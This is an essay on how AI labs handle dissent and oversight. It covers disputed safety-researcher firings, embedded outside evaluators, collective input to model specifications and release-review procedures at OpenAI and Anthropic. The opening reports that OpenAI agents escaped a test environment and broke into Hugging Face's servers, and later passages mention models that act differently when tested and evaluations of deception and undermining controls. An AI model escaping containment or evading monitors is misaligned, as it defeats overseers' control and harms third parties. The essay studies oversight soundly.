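In an incident disclosed in July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

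When the Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October, OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. It later told Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, that it had found a pattern of misconduct. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026) quotes the company's 9 October statement that the decisions were "not about raising safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI added that it never dismisses staff for raising concerns, and praised the three for being willing to challenge ideas. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) notes that the company did not specify what they had done.

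The researchers had published their own account the day before. In a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, deny wrongdoing and say that they followed the company's norms as they then stood. They also deny leaking information for a September news article about whether people could still monitor the reasoning of OpenAI's newest models. Their explanations differ:

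- Korbak says that OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He replies that talking to METR was his job, and that the company was still developing its rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Wang says that the company cited access to an executive's email. According to the letter, Wang had received the access for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove it, which it failed to do. Wang then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.
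- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. The letter says that he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He believes that OpenAI dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

The public evidence does not establish that OpenAI retaliated against the researchers. Someone can do valuable safety work and still break a legitimate confidentiality rule, and an employer may have good reasons not to publish details of a personnel case. But OpenAI has not released evidence that would let outsiders check its account, and the researchers, who have given their own explanations, have an obvious interest in the outcome.

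The letter's warning about a chilling effect does not depend on who is right. If staff cannot tell what conduct led to a dismissal, cautious people will avoid anything like it, including permitted contact with evaluators. The letter says colleagues were already afraid to speak, but offers no survey or other measure of this. It asks OpenAI to explain clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, keep its promise to host independent auditors, and preserve people's ability to monitor its models.

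Whatever the facts of such a case, a lab could handle it better by giving the employee the allegations in writing and time to answer them before deciding. The letter mentions a rumour about a shared board-level memo, which the three say nobody at OpenAI had ever raised with them. If the employee has recently raised safety concerns or worked with an outside evaluator, the lab could also have an outside investigator examine the evidence and publish a short finding on whether that work influenced the decision. This would protect both the employee and the company from false accusations.

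### Leaving in order to object

David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned at about the same time and explained his reasons in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay. Robinson described his former colleagues as smart and hard-working, but argued OpenAI was rushing from one launch to the next without enough care. He thought AI companies should learn from nuclear power plants, which use slow planning and layers of backup so that one human mistake cannot cause a disaster.

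OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

Robinson's resignation is separate from the dismissals and is not evidence about them. Under OpenAI's old exit terms, an essay like his could have put a former employee's equity at risk, so the limits on non-disparagement agreements are valuable. But resigning to object has a serious drawback, because the lab loses someone who could have objected to the next release from inside, even though the public gains a critic.

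### Outside reviewers inside the lab

A lab cannot dismiss an outside reviewer for disagreeing, because the reviewer works for another organisation, but it can withdraw the reviewer's access. Until recently, evaluators often tested only a finished model shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and some risks depend on how the company monitors its models. Apollo, which studies whether AI models deceive people, therefore wants evaluators to work inside labs with the same access as employees.

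Anthropic began giving METR this kind of access in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators need expertise and independence and should not own equity in the company they assess.

In November OpenAI announced agreements for narrower projects with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine their own training or the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of how well the company's internal tests detect deception,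 manipulation and cheating.

| | METR at Anthropic | Four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic grants | Specific projects, which OpenAI and each assessor agree |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it, and METR can disclose that it did | OpenAI can remove confidential information, and Apollo can publicly explain the limits of its work |
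| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Each assessor publishes, but OpenAI can request a delay |

The right to publish is valuable because it lets readers see criticism that a private exchange would hide. When METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, it published both its original review and an updated one that accounted for expected changes to the report, with an appendix on the differences. Readers could see METR's first criticism as well as its later opinion.

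Even a reviewer who is free to publish a conclusion may be unable to show why it is right. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other AI developers move faster, which is a plausible safety reason as well as a commercial one. METR listed what it could and could not discuss, so readers know where the gaps are, but they cannot judge the evidence, much of which METR considered open to several interpretations. A second evaluator with access to the full text could check whether the redactions hide a serious disagreement.

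Delaying an outside assessor's findings can do as much harm as redacting them. If a lab releases a model in two weeks and its assessor must wait a month to publish, the criticism comes after the decision. Any delay should therefore have a fixed limit, and assessors should be able to send urgent objections to the lab's board at once.

### Who can end the access

Outside reviewers depend on the lab in other ways. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some lab staff. Gyges wrote before METR's embedded work began, so the essay is not evidence that METR has been lenient. But Gyges is right about authority. METR works inside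 Anthropic by agreement and lacks the legal powers of bank supervisors, to whom Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators.

Anthropic's scaling policy bars external reviewers of its risk reports from having a financial interest in the company, or family members, romantic partners or housemates who work there. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission, must approve the choice of reviewer. These rules do not exclude reviewers who have friends at the company or hope to get more work from it. The policy requires a full external review when a report has significant redactions and covers models that have crossed its threshold for automating AI research. The trust can also request a review of any risk report, but that review may be private.

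Disputes over outside assessors' access have already begun at OpenAI. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In December, EconoTimes reported Apollo's claim that OpenAI had narrowed Apollo's project so much that it might not reach a definite finding (*Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo could say this publicly because it had negotiated the right to explain the limits on its work. An assessor without that right might have had to publish an inconclusive report that readers mistook for reassurance.

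A longer contract would make evaluators less dependent on the lab's approval. It could require the lab to give several months' notice and publish its reason if it ends or narrows an evaluator's access, and let the evaluator reply. Money from several labs or an independent fund would also help, because no single lab could threaten an evaluator's income. Evaluators will still need staff to tell them where to look, so the contract should also state what staff may show them and protect those who do.

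## Writing and changing model specifications

Staff who feel safe enough to object still need a point in the process when an objection can change the outcome. A model specification has no single launch date that could serve as that point, because labs revise the text a few clauses at a time. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish their specifications, explain roughly how they write them and have asked the public for views, but neither publishes a regular record of its staff's objections and its responses to them.

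### Who writes the text

Anyone at OpenAI can comment on the Model Spec or propose a change. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of people have contributed text, many more have weighed in, and a broad group from several departments approves the final version. Most changes start with public feedback, problems that staff notice in testing, new safety policies or new products. An open document lets a specialist who knows something the drafters do not contribute without being invited. But OpenAI does not name the approvers, or explain how many of them must agree and what happens to comments they reject. The company says real consensus is often possible once people write down the trade-offs precisely. That is plausible, but outsiders can't tell how many dissenters changed their minds and how many gave up.

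A clause's effect on a minority depends partly on its authority level. Users and developers cannot override rules at the top two levels, root and system, which mostly concern catastrophic risks, physical harm and the law. Defaults, such as the model's usual tone, are at lower levels, and a user who dislikes one can ask for something else. A lab with limited time should therefore deliberate most carefully about the rules that users and developers cannot override. In OpenAI's public consultation, however, the company is less likely to adopt a proposal the higher the level it affects. This makes sense for a rule against helping to build weapons, since a survey cannot measure that danger, but it makes less sense for a root rule about how a model talks to lonely people.

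OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list four updates to the Model Spec between September 2025 and August 2026. The October update extended the guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, the December update added principles for users under 18, and the latest clarified how models should relate to teenagers. The notes describe what changed and sometimes why, but they don't include any objections to the changes.

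Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* mainly for Claude to read. The document describes itself as the final authority on the company's vision for Claude and credits many contributors inside and outside the company, as well as several Claude models. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic asked experts in law, philosophy, theology and psychology for feedback. Joe Carlsmith, one of the drafters who discuss their work openly, gave a talk at Yale Law School on how to write such documents (*Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, 2026), speaking for himself and not for Anthropic.

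Anthropic says that parts of the constitution may later look deeply wrong and that it intends to revise them. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic go further and commit to always consulting Amanda Askell, the document's main author, and the latest Claude Opus model about any change, and to saying publicly if it overrides either of them. This would at least reveal that there was a disagreement, though not the reasons for it, and it would not help anyone else who objected.

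### What OpenAI asked 1,000 people

In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of its collective alignment project. *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. Participants had to be able to read English but could write in their own language. Earlier pilot studies with a similar number of people had already informed the version of the Model Spec announced in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025).

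Each participant saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, with four possible answers to each. They ranked the answers, explained their choices, scored a list of criteria for a good answer and could add criteria of their own. They did not read the Model Spec, meet, question an expert or hear one another's reasons. The project therefore collected more detailed opinions than most surveys do, but it was not a deliberation.

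To compare these opinions with the Model Spec, OpenAI had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers by how well they followed the text. People agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The figure depends on the model as well as the text, because a phrase such as "generally fulfill requests" can support several rankings. The average could also hide a small group that usually disagreed. If 2 per cent of participants agreed with the model only 20 per cent of the time and everyone else agreed 81 per cent of the time, the average would still be about 80 per cent.

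OpenAI then turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In one, a model looked for patterns, drafted new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The automated method can handle far more responses, but it missed things the researcher caught. In one conversation, the researcher inferred that participants would want the model to pick up on an indirect sign of suicidal intent, but the automated method did not make that inference.

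OpenAI reviewed the proposals internally, adopting some, postponing some and rejecting others. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary, reproduces one adopted change. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it did not exploit the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. The new text allows political content written for a broad audience, on the same condition, and adds that this applies regardless of the topic, politician or party. The change mostly clarified an existing rule. According to the September 2025 release notes, the project also led to improvements in the sections on safety limits and on seeking the truth.

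OpenAI did not adopt two popular requests. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular people, which the company refused because someone could use it to target voters individually on a large scale. A large share also supported erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI agreed in principle but said it needed more research and product work to do this responsibly. As LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) points out, these cases show that the company keeps final authority.

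OpenAI deserves credit for publishing both refusals and its reasons. But it never asked participants whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant. It also deliberately focused on preferences "shared across the crowd" and left disagreement among participants for later research, so a concern that only a few people held had little chance of becoming a proposal.

### What the averages hide

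In January 2026, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) released about 15,000 criteria that participants had written and scored for 986 requests. For each request, participants rated six ready-made criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could then write and rate their own. No other participant saw these additions. If one person wrote that an answer should mention a particular danger, the data cannot show whether the others disagreed, didn't care or had never thought of it. The person who wrote it also had no chance to find others who agreed.

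On average, about 17 people responded to each request. If participants were a random sample, there would be a 71 per cent chance that none of the 17 belonged to a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population. Averaging the ratings also hides disagreement. If eight people rate a criterion 10 and eight rate it −10, the average is zero, the same as if everyone were indifferent.

Hitzig and colleagues published two versions of the data. The full version keeps all the usable criteria, even when they conflict. The core version merges similar criteria and keeps up to four compatible ones per request, chosen by highest average rating. The researchers acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants. One request was about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Some participants wanted the answer to include the Islamic context, and others wanted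 no religious commentary unless the user asked for it. The core version includes neither criterion. It keeps the effect on gender equality but leaves out the more pointed criterion that the answer describe patriarchal power.

The full version's scoring formula gives lone participants more weight. It multiplies a criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion rated 10 by its author alone scores the same (10 × 1 = 10) as one that 16 people rated at an average of 5 (5 × 2 = 10). This helps people with rare knowledge, but it equally helps someone with an odd preference who always gives the maximum. Whatever the formula, someone has to read the reasons to distinguish the two.

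In a follow-up with 982 people, the scores predicted which of two answers an individual preferred a little over 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They matched the crowd's average ordering on about 75 per cent of pairs. Averaging removes random noise, which explains some of the difference, but it also removes real disagreement. Hitzig and colleagues suggest reporting results separately for subgroups when a request divides people. They also used language models to discard criteria that seemed unclear, irrelevant or too subjective. A lab that copies the method should have a person read the discarded criteria, because a poorly expressed concern may still be a good one.

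### Anthropic's public constitution of 2023

Anthropic had tried a more open method two years earlier. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how the company and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public write principles for a chatbot. The two organizations recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. They excluded people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilots without this filter had produced poor data. The filter also removed people who don't follow the subject but whom chatbots might one day affect.

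The participants used Polis, the platform that scores statements by their support across opinion groups. The organisers supplied 21 example statements, and people could add their own after voting on at least 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and statements that training could not put into effect, which left 275. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no means of reporting anything. That was a reasonable ground for leaving it out of a constitution, but a lab should pass such a demand on to a team that could act on it.

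Polis sorted the participants into only two opinion groups, which is too coarse a division to protect most small minorities. The researchers also had to decide how much support a statement needed to be included. Anthropic's own constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, so they took the public's highest-scoring statements until they also had 95, which put the cut-off at a score of 0.723. They matched the number to keep the training comparable and because they had no better reference point. As a result, whether a public concern was included depended partly on how many ideas Anthropic's constitution already contained.

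About half the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities, and it more often described good behaviour than bad. The researchers trained one model on each constitution, otherwise identically. The two models did about equally well on language and mathematics tests. The public model showed less bias on all nine social dimensions of a standard test, with a comparatively large improvement on disability. It also more often answered controversial questions that have a factual answer, such as whether the Moon landing was fake. Surprisingly, its answers matched Americans' political opinions less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points across the political spectrum, probably because it more often declined to give an opinion. Raters noticed little difference in helpfulness. The paper describes its harmlessness scores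 inconsistently, so we can't tell from them which model was safer.

The experiment showed that public principles can change a model without making it less capable. The experiment also had a small direct effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024 the company announced that it had added a principle on respect for disability rights to the constitution for its Claude 3 models, and credited the experiment. The principle is a good example of a minority concern that most people support once someone raises it. The experiment provides less evidence about concerns that the majority would reject.

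### An expert council and a plan for erotica

Experts can supply knowledge that a survey misses. On 14 October 2025, OpenAI announced a council of researchers and clinicians to advise it on mental health and healthy use of its products. OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) states that the members advise while the company remains responsible for decisions. Some members had already advised OpenAI individually on parental controls, and the company says their feedback shaped the tone of its messages to families.

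Hours after introducing the council, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for adults. Staff had no warning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Altman defended the plan that week by arguing that OpenAI was not the world's moral police (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The council had held its first session the week before, but it is unclear whether members knew about the plan beforehand.

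The Journal reported that the council unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026. Its eight members warned that users could become emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and that minors would find a way to get access, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. One member feared that OpenAI would create a "sexy suicide coach". At one point the company's age check mistook about 12 per cent of minors for adults. That would be about 12 million people, based on the 100 million weekly underage users reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*.

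OpenAI continued the work, then postponed the launch in early March. Later that month, a spokesperson confirmed to the Financial Times that the project was "on hold", according to Business Today's *OpenAI shelves erotic chatbot plans indefinitely amid safety fears, investor pushback* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) says the advisers helped force the retreat. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* instead says investor criticism and internal resistance were decisive. The company also had technical problems and wanted to focus on its main products.

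OpenAI ended up doing what the council's members had asked, and they may have influenced the staff and investors who also objected, so this evidence does not support calling the council a token body. But the council could not block the plan, and its unanimous warning did not stop the work at once. The public learned of the warning only from the press. If OpenAI had been required to publish it with a written reply, outsiders could have judged how seriously the company took the advice.

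The case also shows that the answers a lab gets depend on whom it asks and how. Many participants in the August survey had wanted erotica, while all the experts opposed OpenAI's plan for it. OpenAI lists as a limitation of the study that participants compared answers without weighing erotica against children's safety or emotional reliance. The experts knew about those risks but may have thought less about adults who want the company to leave them alone. A procedure that brought both groups together could have let them consider whether adults should have the option separately from whether the age check was good enough.

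### Finding the clauses that need discussion

A specification may contain hundreds of rules, and a lab cannot hold an assembly on each, but stress tests can help it choose which ones to discuss. In *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude had expressed in real conversations, then had a model write requests that made both values in a pair hard to satisfy. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural communities less than wealthy cities, which sets fairness against business success. Claude Opus 4 argued strongly for lower prices, while GPT-4.1 stressed profitability.

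The researchers put more than 300,000 such requests to 12 models from four companies. They scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it) and measured how widely the scores varied. At least two models differed meaningfully on over 220,000 requests. On more than 70,000, some models favoured a value that others opposed.

They then checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec. On requests that divided the models, all five broke the Spec between 5 and 13 times as often as usual. Many of these cases exposed clauses that conflict. For example, under the Spec, models should assume that users mean well but also withhold dangerous information, and they can't always do both fully when a user requests risky research material. Other cases exposed vague wording. Three models acting as judges agreed only moderately on whether an answer complied (a score of 0.42,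 where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

A lab can sort the results by clause and ask someone to read a sample for each. If the judges disagree about what a sentence means, the drafters can usually rewrite it themselves. If everyone understands the sentence but two acceptable values conflict, more precise wording will not resolve the conflict, and the lab has to decide whose interests should give way. Those clauses need deliberation, starting with the ones that could cause serious harm or that users cannot override.

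One limitation of the test is that its values came from conversations with Claude, and mostly Claude models did the scoring. Models may also disagree because of their training data rather than any specification. More importantly for minorities, the method detects only disagreements between models, so it would not flag an answer that all 12 give but that harms a few users. The test suite in Guo and Wolfe (2026), *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, instead measures how well models follow the Model Spec, so a model could get full marks for following a harmful clause perfectly. A lab should therefore also use complaints, clinicians' reports and staff objections to choose clauses.

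### One clause, step by step

In October 2025 OpenAI added a root-level section to the Model Spec called "Respect real-world ties". It discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. Suppose some housebound users complain that they have few people to turn to, and that it hurts when the model keeps mentioning friends and family. People who have had psychosis or mania may want those reminders, because they know how easily a long conversation can cut them off from others. Both groups are small, and a clause that suits one may harm the other.

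The procedure below combines methods from the earlier sections. "Tested" means that someone has used the step and reported what happened, not that the step is proven to improve decisions.

| Step | Status | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Private written views | Tested elsewhere | Nominal groups and Delphi panels |
| Oversampled affected users | Tested elsewhere | The Silicon Valley broadband panel |
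| Joint drafting panel | Untested | Standards committees, which rarely include affected users |
| Group-sensitive vote | Tested at an AI lab | Collective Constitutional AI |
| Required replies | Tested elsewhere | The US nuclear regulator and W3C |
| Review date with measures set in advance | Untested | OpenAI's frequent but unscheduled revisions |

No lab has published a trial of the whole sequence.

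The lab first gives the clause, the complaints and the stress-test results to about a dozen staff and outside specialists. Each privately writes down who could be harmed, how badly and on what evidence. A psychiatrist might write that people often drop their friends early in a manic episode, before anyone notices they are ill. A disability specialist might point out that the model tells users to call relatives even after they have said they have none. The organiser keeps every concern that anyone ranks first.

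Next, the lab recruits 60 adults. It chooses 36 from its users by lottery. It reserves 12 places for people who are housebound or very isolated, and 12 for people who have had psychosis or mania. It should recruit these two smaller groups through disability and patient organisations, with clinical support available, and must not search private conversations for symptoms. People in an acute episode can't take part, so clinicians should report on what happens to them. The two smaller groups first meet separately online, with a moderator and a fair summary of the other group's case, and then everyone meets in mixed groups.

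A panel of nine then drafts the options. It has two members from each of the three groups, a clinician and two of the lab's specification writers. Suppose it produces three drafts. Draft A keeps the present clause. Draft B lets adults turn the reminders off. Draft C does too, but the model turns them back on if it sees signs of mania, delusions or a crisis. Staff have a model answer the same few hundred requests under each draft, so that participants can judge the answers as well as the principles.

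The participants vote privately and can approve as many drafts as they like. The votes might look like this.

| Draft | Lottery users (36) | Isolated users (12) | Users with past psychosis or mania (12) | Total | Lowest approval in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: keep the reminders | 27 | 2 | 10 | 39 | 17% |
| B: adults can turn them off | 20 | 11 | 1 | 32 | 8% |
| C: off, but back on at signs of illness | 20 | 9 | 8 | 37 | 56% |

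Draft A wins a simple count, although only two of the 12 isolated users can accept it. Weighting the votes to match the population would increase A's lead, because the lottery users like it best. Draft C, which most people in every group accept, wins if the drafts are ranked by their lowest approval rate in any group.

Some people still oppose C, and they could be right whatever the vote count. Suppose one of the four people with past psychosis or mania who did not approve C objects that the model will recognise mania too late. The executive responsible for the specification must reply in writing before deciding. Answering the objection probably requires measuring how often the model misses early signs of mania in test conversations written by clinicians. If it misses many, the lab could also bring the reminders back after several nights of very long conversations. If the executive rejects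 the objection, the person who raised it can appeal to someone outside the team, and the lab publishes the objection and the reply with the new text, leaving out anything that would identify that person.

Finally, the lab schedules a review for six months later and decides in advance what it will measure. It could count complaints from each group, ask the 24 affected participants about their experience and have clinicians check how often the reminders failed to return. If the lab skips the review, the old clause comes back into force, so that forgetting the review doesn't turn a risky experiment into permanent policy.

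### What could go wrong

Cost is a minor objection for a lab like OpenAI, whose value The Decoder put at $730 billion in March 2026. Paying 60 people $250 a day for four days would cost $60,000, plus moderators, clinicians and recruitment. Staff time is scarcer, because someone senior has to read and answer the objections. A lab could perhaps handle a few clauses a year this way and should leave most wording changes to its ordinary process.

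The procedure might take ten weeks. OpenAI tries to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, so ten weeks is feasible for a planned change. It is far too long if a model has started to encourage delusions. In an emergency, the lab should change the text at once, give the new clause an expiry date, and deliberate before the clause expires.

Sixty people cannot represent the world, and larger projects have not managed it either. Only Americans contributed to Anthropic's public constitution. OpenAI's survey reached 19 countries but excluded anyone who could not read English. This is a serious gap for a clause on loneliness, because ideas about family and mental illness vary between countries. The lab could hold similar panels in several languages and publish their results separately, since a global average would again hide the views of smaller countries. If the panels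 disagree, a default that varies by place or that users can change may be better than a single rule. OpenAI has raised the possibility of several defaults that reflect different values. The panels are mainly meant to discover concerns, though, and even an unrepresentative panel can do that.

Some minorities want things that would hurt other people. In one of the CoVal requests, a fictional manager asked how to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Under at least one criterion, the model should help as long as its advice was legal, and participants rated that criterion negatively on average. Under a group-sensitive vote, people with such views could form a group and lower the score of any draft that protects women. The lab should therefore publish the limits that no vote can change, such as those on discrimination and serious physical harm, before it recruits anyone. It should also reserve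 seats for people whom a proposal could harm, even if they never use the product. Majorities can also make harmful demands, such as the tailored political content that many of OpenAI's participants wanted.

The hardest objection is that a panel vote could let the lab avoid responsibility. The lab trains the model, knows things it cannot tell a panel and will have to answer for any harm, so it should not be able to excuse a bad clause by pointing out that 60 people voted for it. The vote in this procedure is therefore advisory, and a named executive makes the decision. But the executive may have a conflict of interest. According to the Journal, Altman suggested that erotica would increase growth and revenue. A companion that never mentions other people might also increase them. Although the Model Spec commits OpenAI to optimising answers for users' benefit and not for revenue or unhelpful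 time on the site, an appeal about emotional reliance should still go to someone whose pay does not depend on how much people use ChatGPT.

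## Deciding whether to release a model

A release review rarely has the ten weeks that a lab might spend on one clause of a specification, and most of the people who know enough to object are staff. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish rules for judging the most serious risks of their models, so we can trace how an objection is supposed to be handled at each company.

### An objection at OpenAI

Suppose a biologist at OpenAI believes that a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, although it did not cross the danger threshold in the company's tests. The main rules for deciding whether to release it are in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets Californian and European law, and refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for details on deployment decisions. When OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier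 Governance Framework* in May, it said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach.

The biologist's concern has to fall within the rules. The Preparedness Framework covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and it tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. It would not help a colleague who thinks the model flatters unstable users. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025, nine days before it began rolling out the sycophantic GPT-4o update. The newer document lists harmful manipulation, but mainly means influence campaigns, and OpenAI calls its approach to them exploratory.

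Before a launch, staff run automated tests and write a report on the model's capabilities. The report includes any "noteworthy observations" that affect how to read the results, so it can include the biologist's doubts if the people writing it agree that they are noteworthy. The report goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for deeper tests, such as a laboratory study. If the model has crossed the threshold, the group also reads a report on the safeguards and recommends whether to deploy.

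OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that the model had done so. The biologist may therefore only need to show that the tests could have missed the danger, which is much easier than proving that the danger exists.

The committee is less helpful to a dissenter. OpenAI's leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints its members for one-year terms and can reappoint them, so a member who wants another term has a reason not to be too difficult. Leadership also appoints the chair, who settles any decision the group has to make. If six members are satisfied and one shares the biologist's doubts, the framework does not require anyone to pass the dissent on. Leadership makes the final decision and can do so without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can review the decision, and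 the board may reverse it.

OpenAI records the group's decision and reasoning. Employees, including the biologist, can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with limits on very sensitive information. The biologist can also report a concern about how the company applied its framework, but the framework does not entitle the biologist to an answer on the biology.

One advantage of giving the chief executive the final decision is that they can't blame a committee for a bad launch. The rule against filibusters also lets a cautious chief executive stop a release immediately. This arrangement protects a minority concern only if the chief executive hears about it and takes it seriously.

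### Stricter rules for training

OpenAI has since described a procedure for training runs that gives dissent a more definite role. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning can continue. OpenAI hopes eventually to produce full safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-backed arguments about how risky something is. Aviation and nuclear power already use them.

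*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by the journalist 卜 for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, summarises OpenAI's safety guidelines for AI training. After the training team has made its case, another employee looks for holes in the argument and independently estimates the risk in a dissent report. The training team must respond before the case goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety, the chief scientist and a research head or vice president. Any of them can veto the run. OpenAI was still putting the guidelines into practice when it published them.

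This procedure combines an assigned critic with a required reply, and lets a worried engineer take an objection to several executives instead of one. If each of three executives has an independent 40 per cent chance of accepting a sound objection, there is a 78 per cent chance that at least one will. But executives who work together every day do not make independent judgments, and the engineer has no veto. The experiments on assigned critics suggest that OpenAI should first look for someone who really doubts the case, and assign the dissent report to a neutral colleague only if nobody does.

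The guidelines cover training but not release. OpenAI could extend the dissent report to releases with little extra work, since much of the evidence would already be in the training file. It would be odd if an executive could stop a training run but not the launch of the model it produced.

### The same objection at Anthropic

At Anthropic, the biologist would have a better chance of reaching the people who decide. Anthropic (2026) still listed version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as current on 2 December. Under that policy, staff specialists draft a risk report and the company asks colleagues to point out weak methods, gaps and missing evidence. The report and the feedback then go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. The drafters may leave the report unchanged, but they are not supposed to keep the criticism from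 the decision-makers. The policy does not specify whether the decision-makers receive the feedback in the critics' own words, which would be safer than a summary by the people they criticised.

The chief executive and the officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment. They then send their decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The directors and trustees therefore normally read the biologist's objection after the decision. The policy also doesn't state what happens if the chief executive and the officer disagree. Approving deployment decisions is one of the officer's duties, so refusing to approve one might amount to a veto. A company should settle whether it does before such a disagreement arises.

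The order changes when Anthropic relies heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its model adds little danger because other companies' models are already dangerous. The board and the trust must then approve the report themselves. This is a sensible precaution, since every lab could use the same argument to justify releasing almost anything. However, the policy does not name anyone to judge whether Anthropic relied on the argument heavily enough to require their approval.

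When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, objectors lost a commitment they could cite. Earlier versions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next danger level. An engineer could point to a missing protection and argue that the policy forbade going ahead. Now the engineer usually has to persuade executives that the risks outweigh the benefits. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes flexibility as the new version's fundamental design principle. That flexibility could help someone who discovers a danger the rules don't cover, but it mostly gives decision-makers more discretion.

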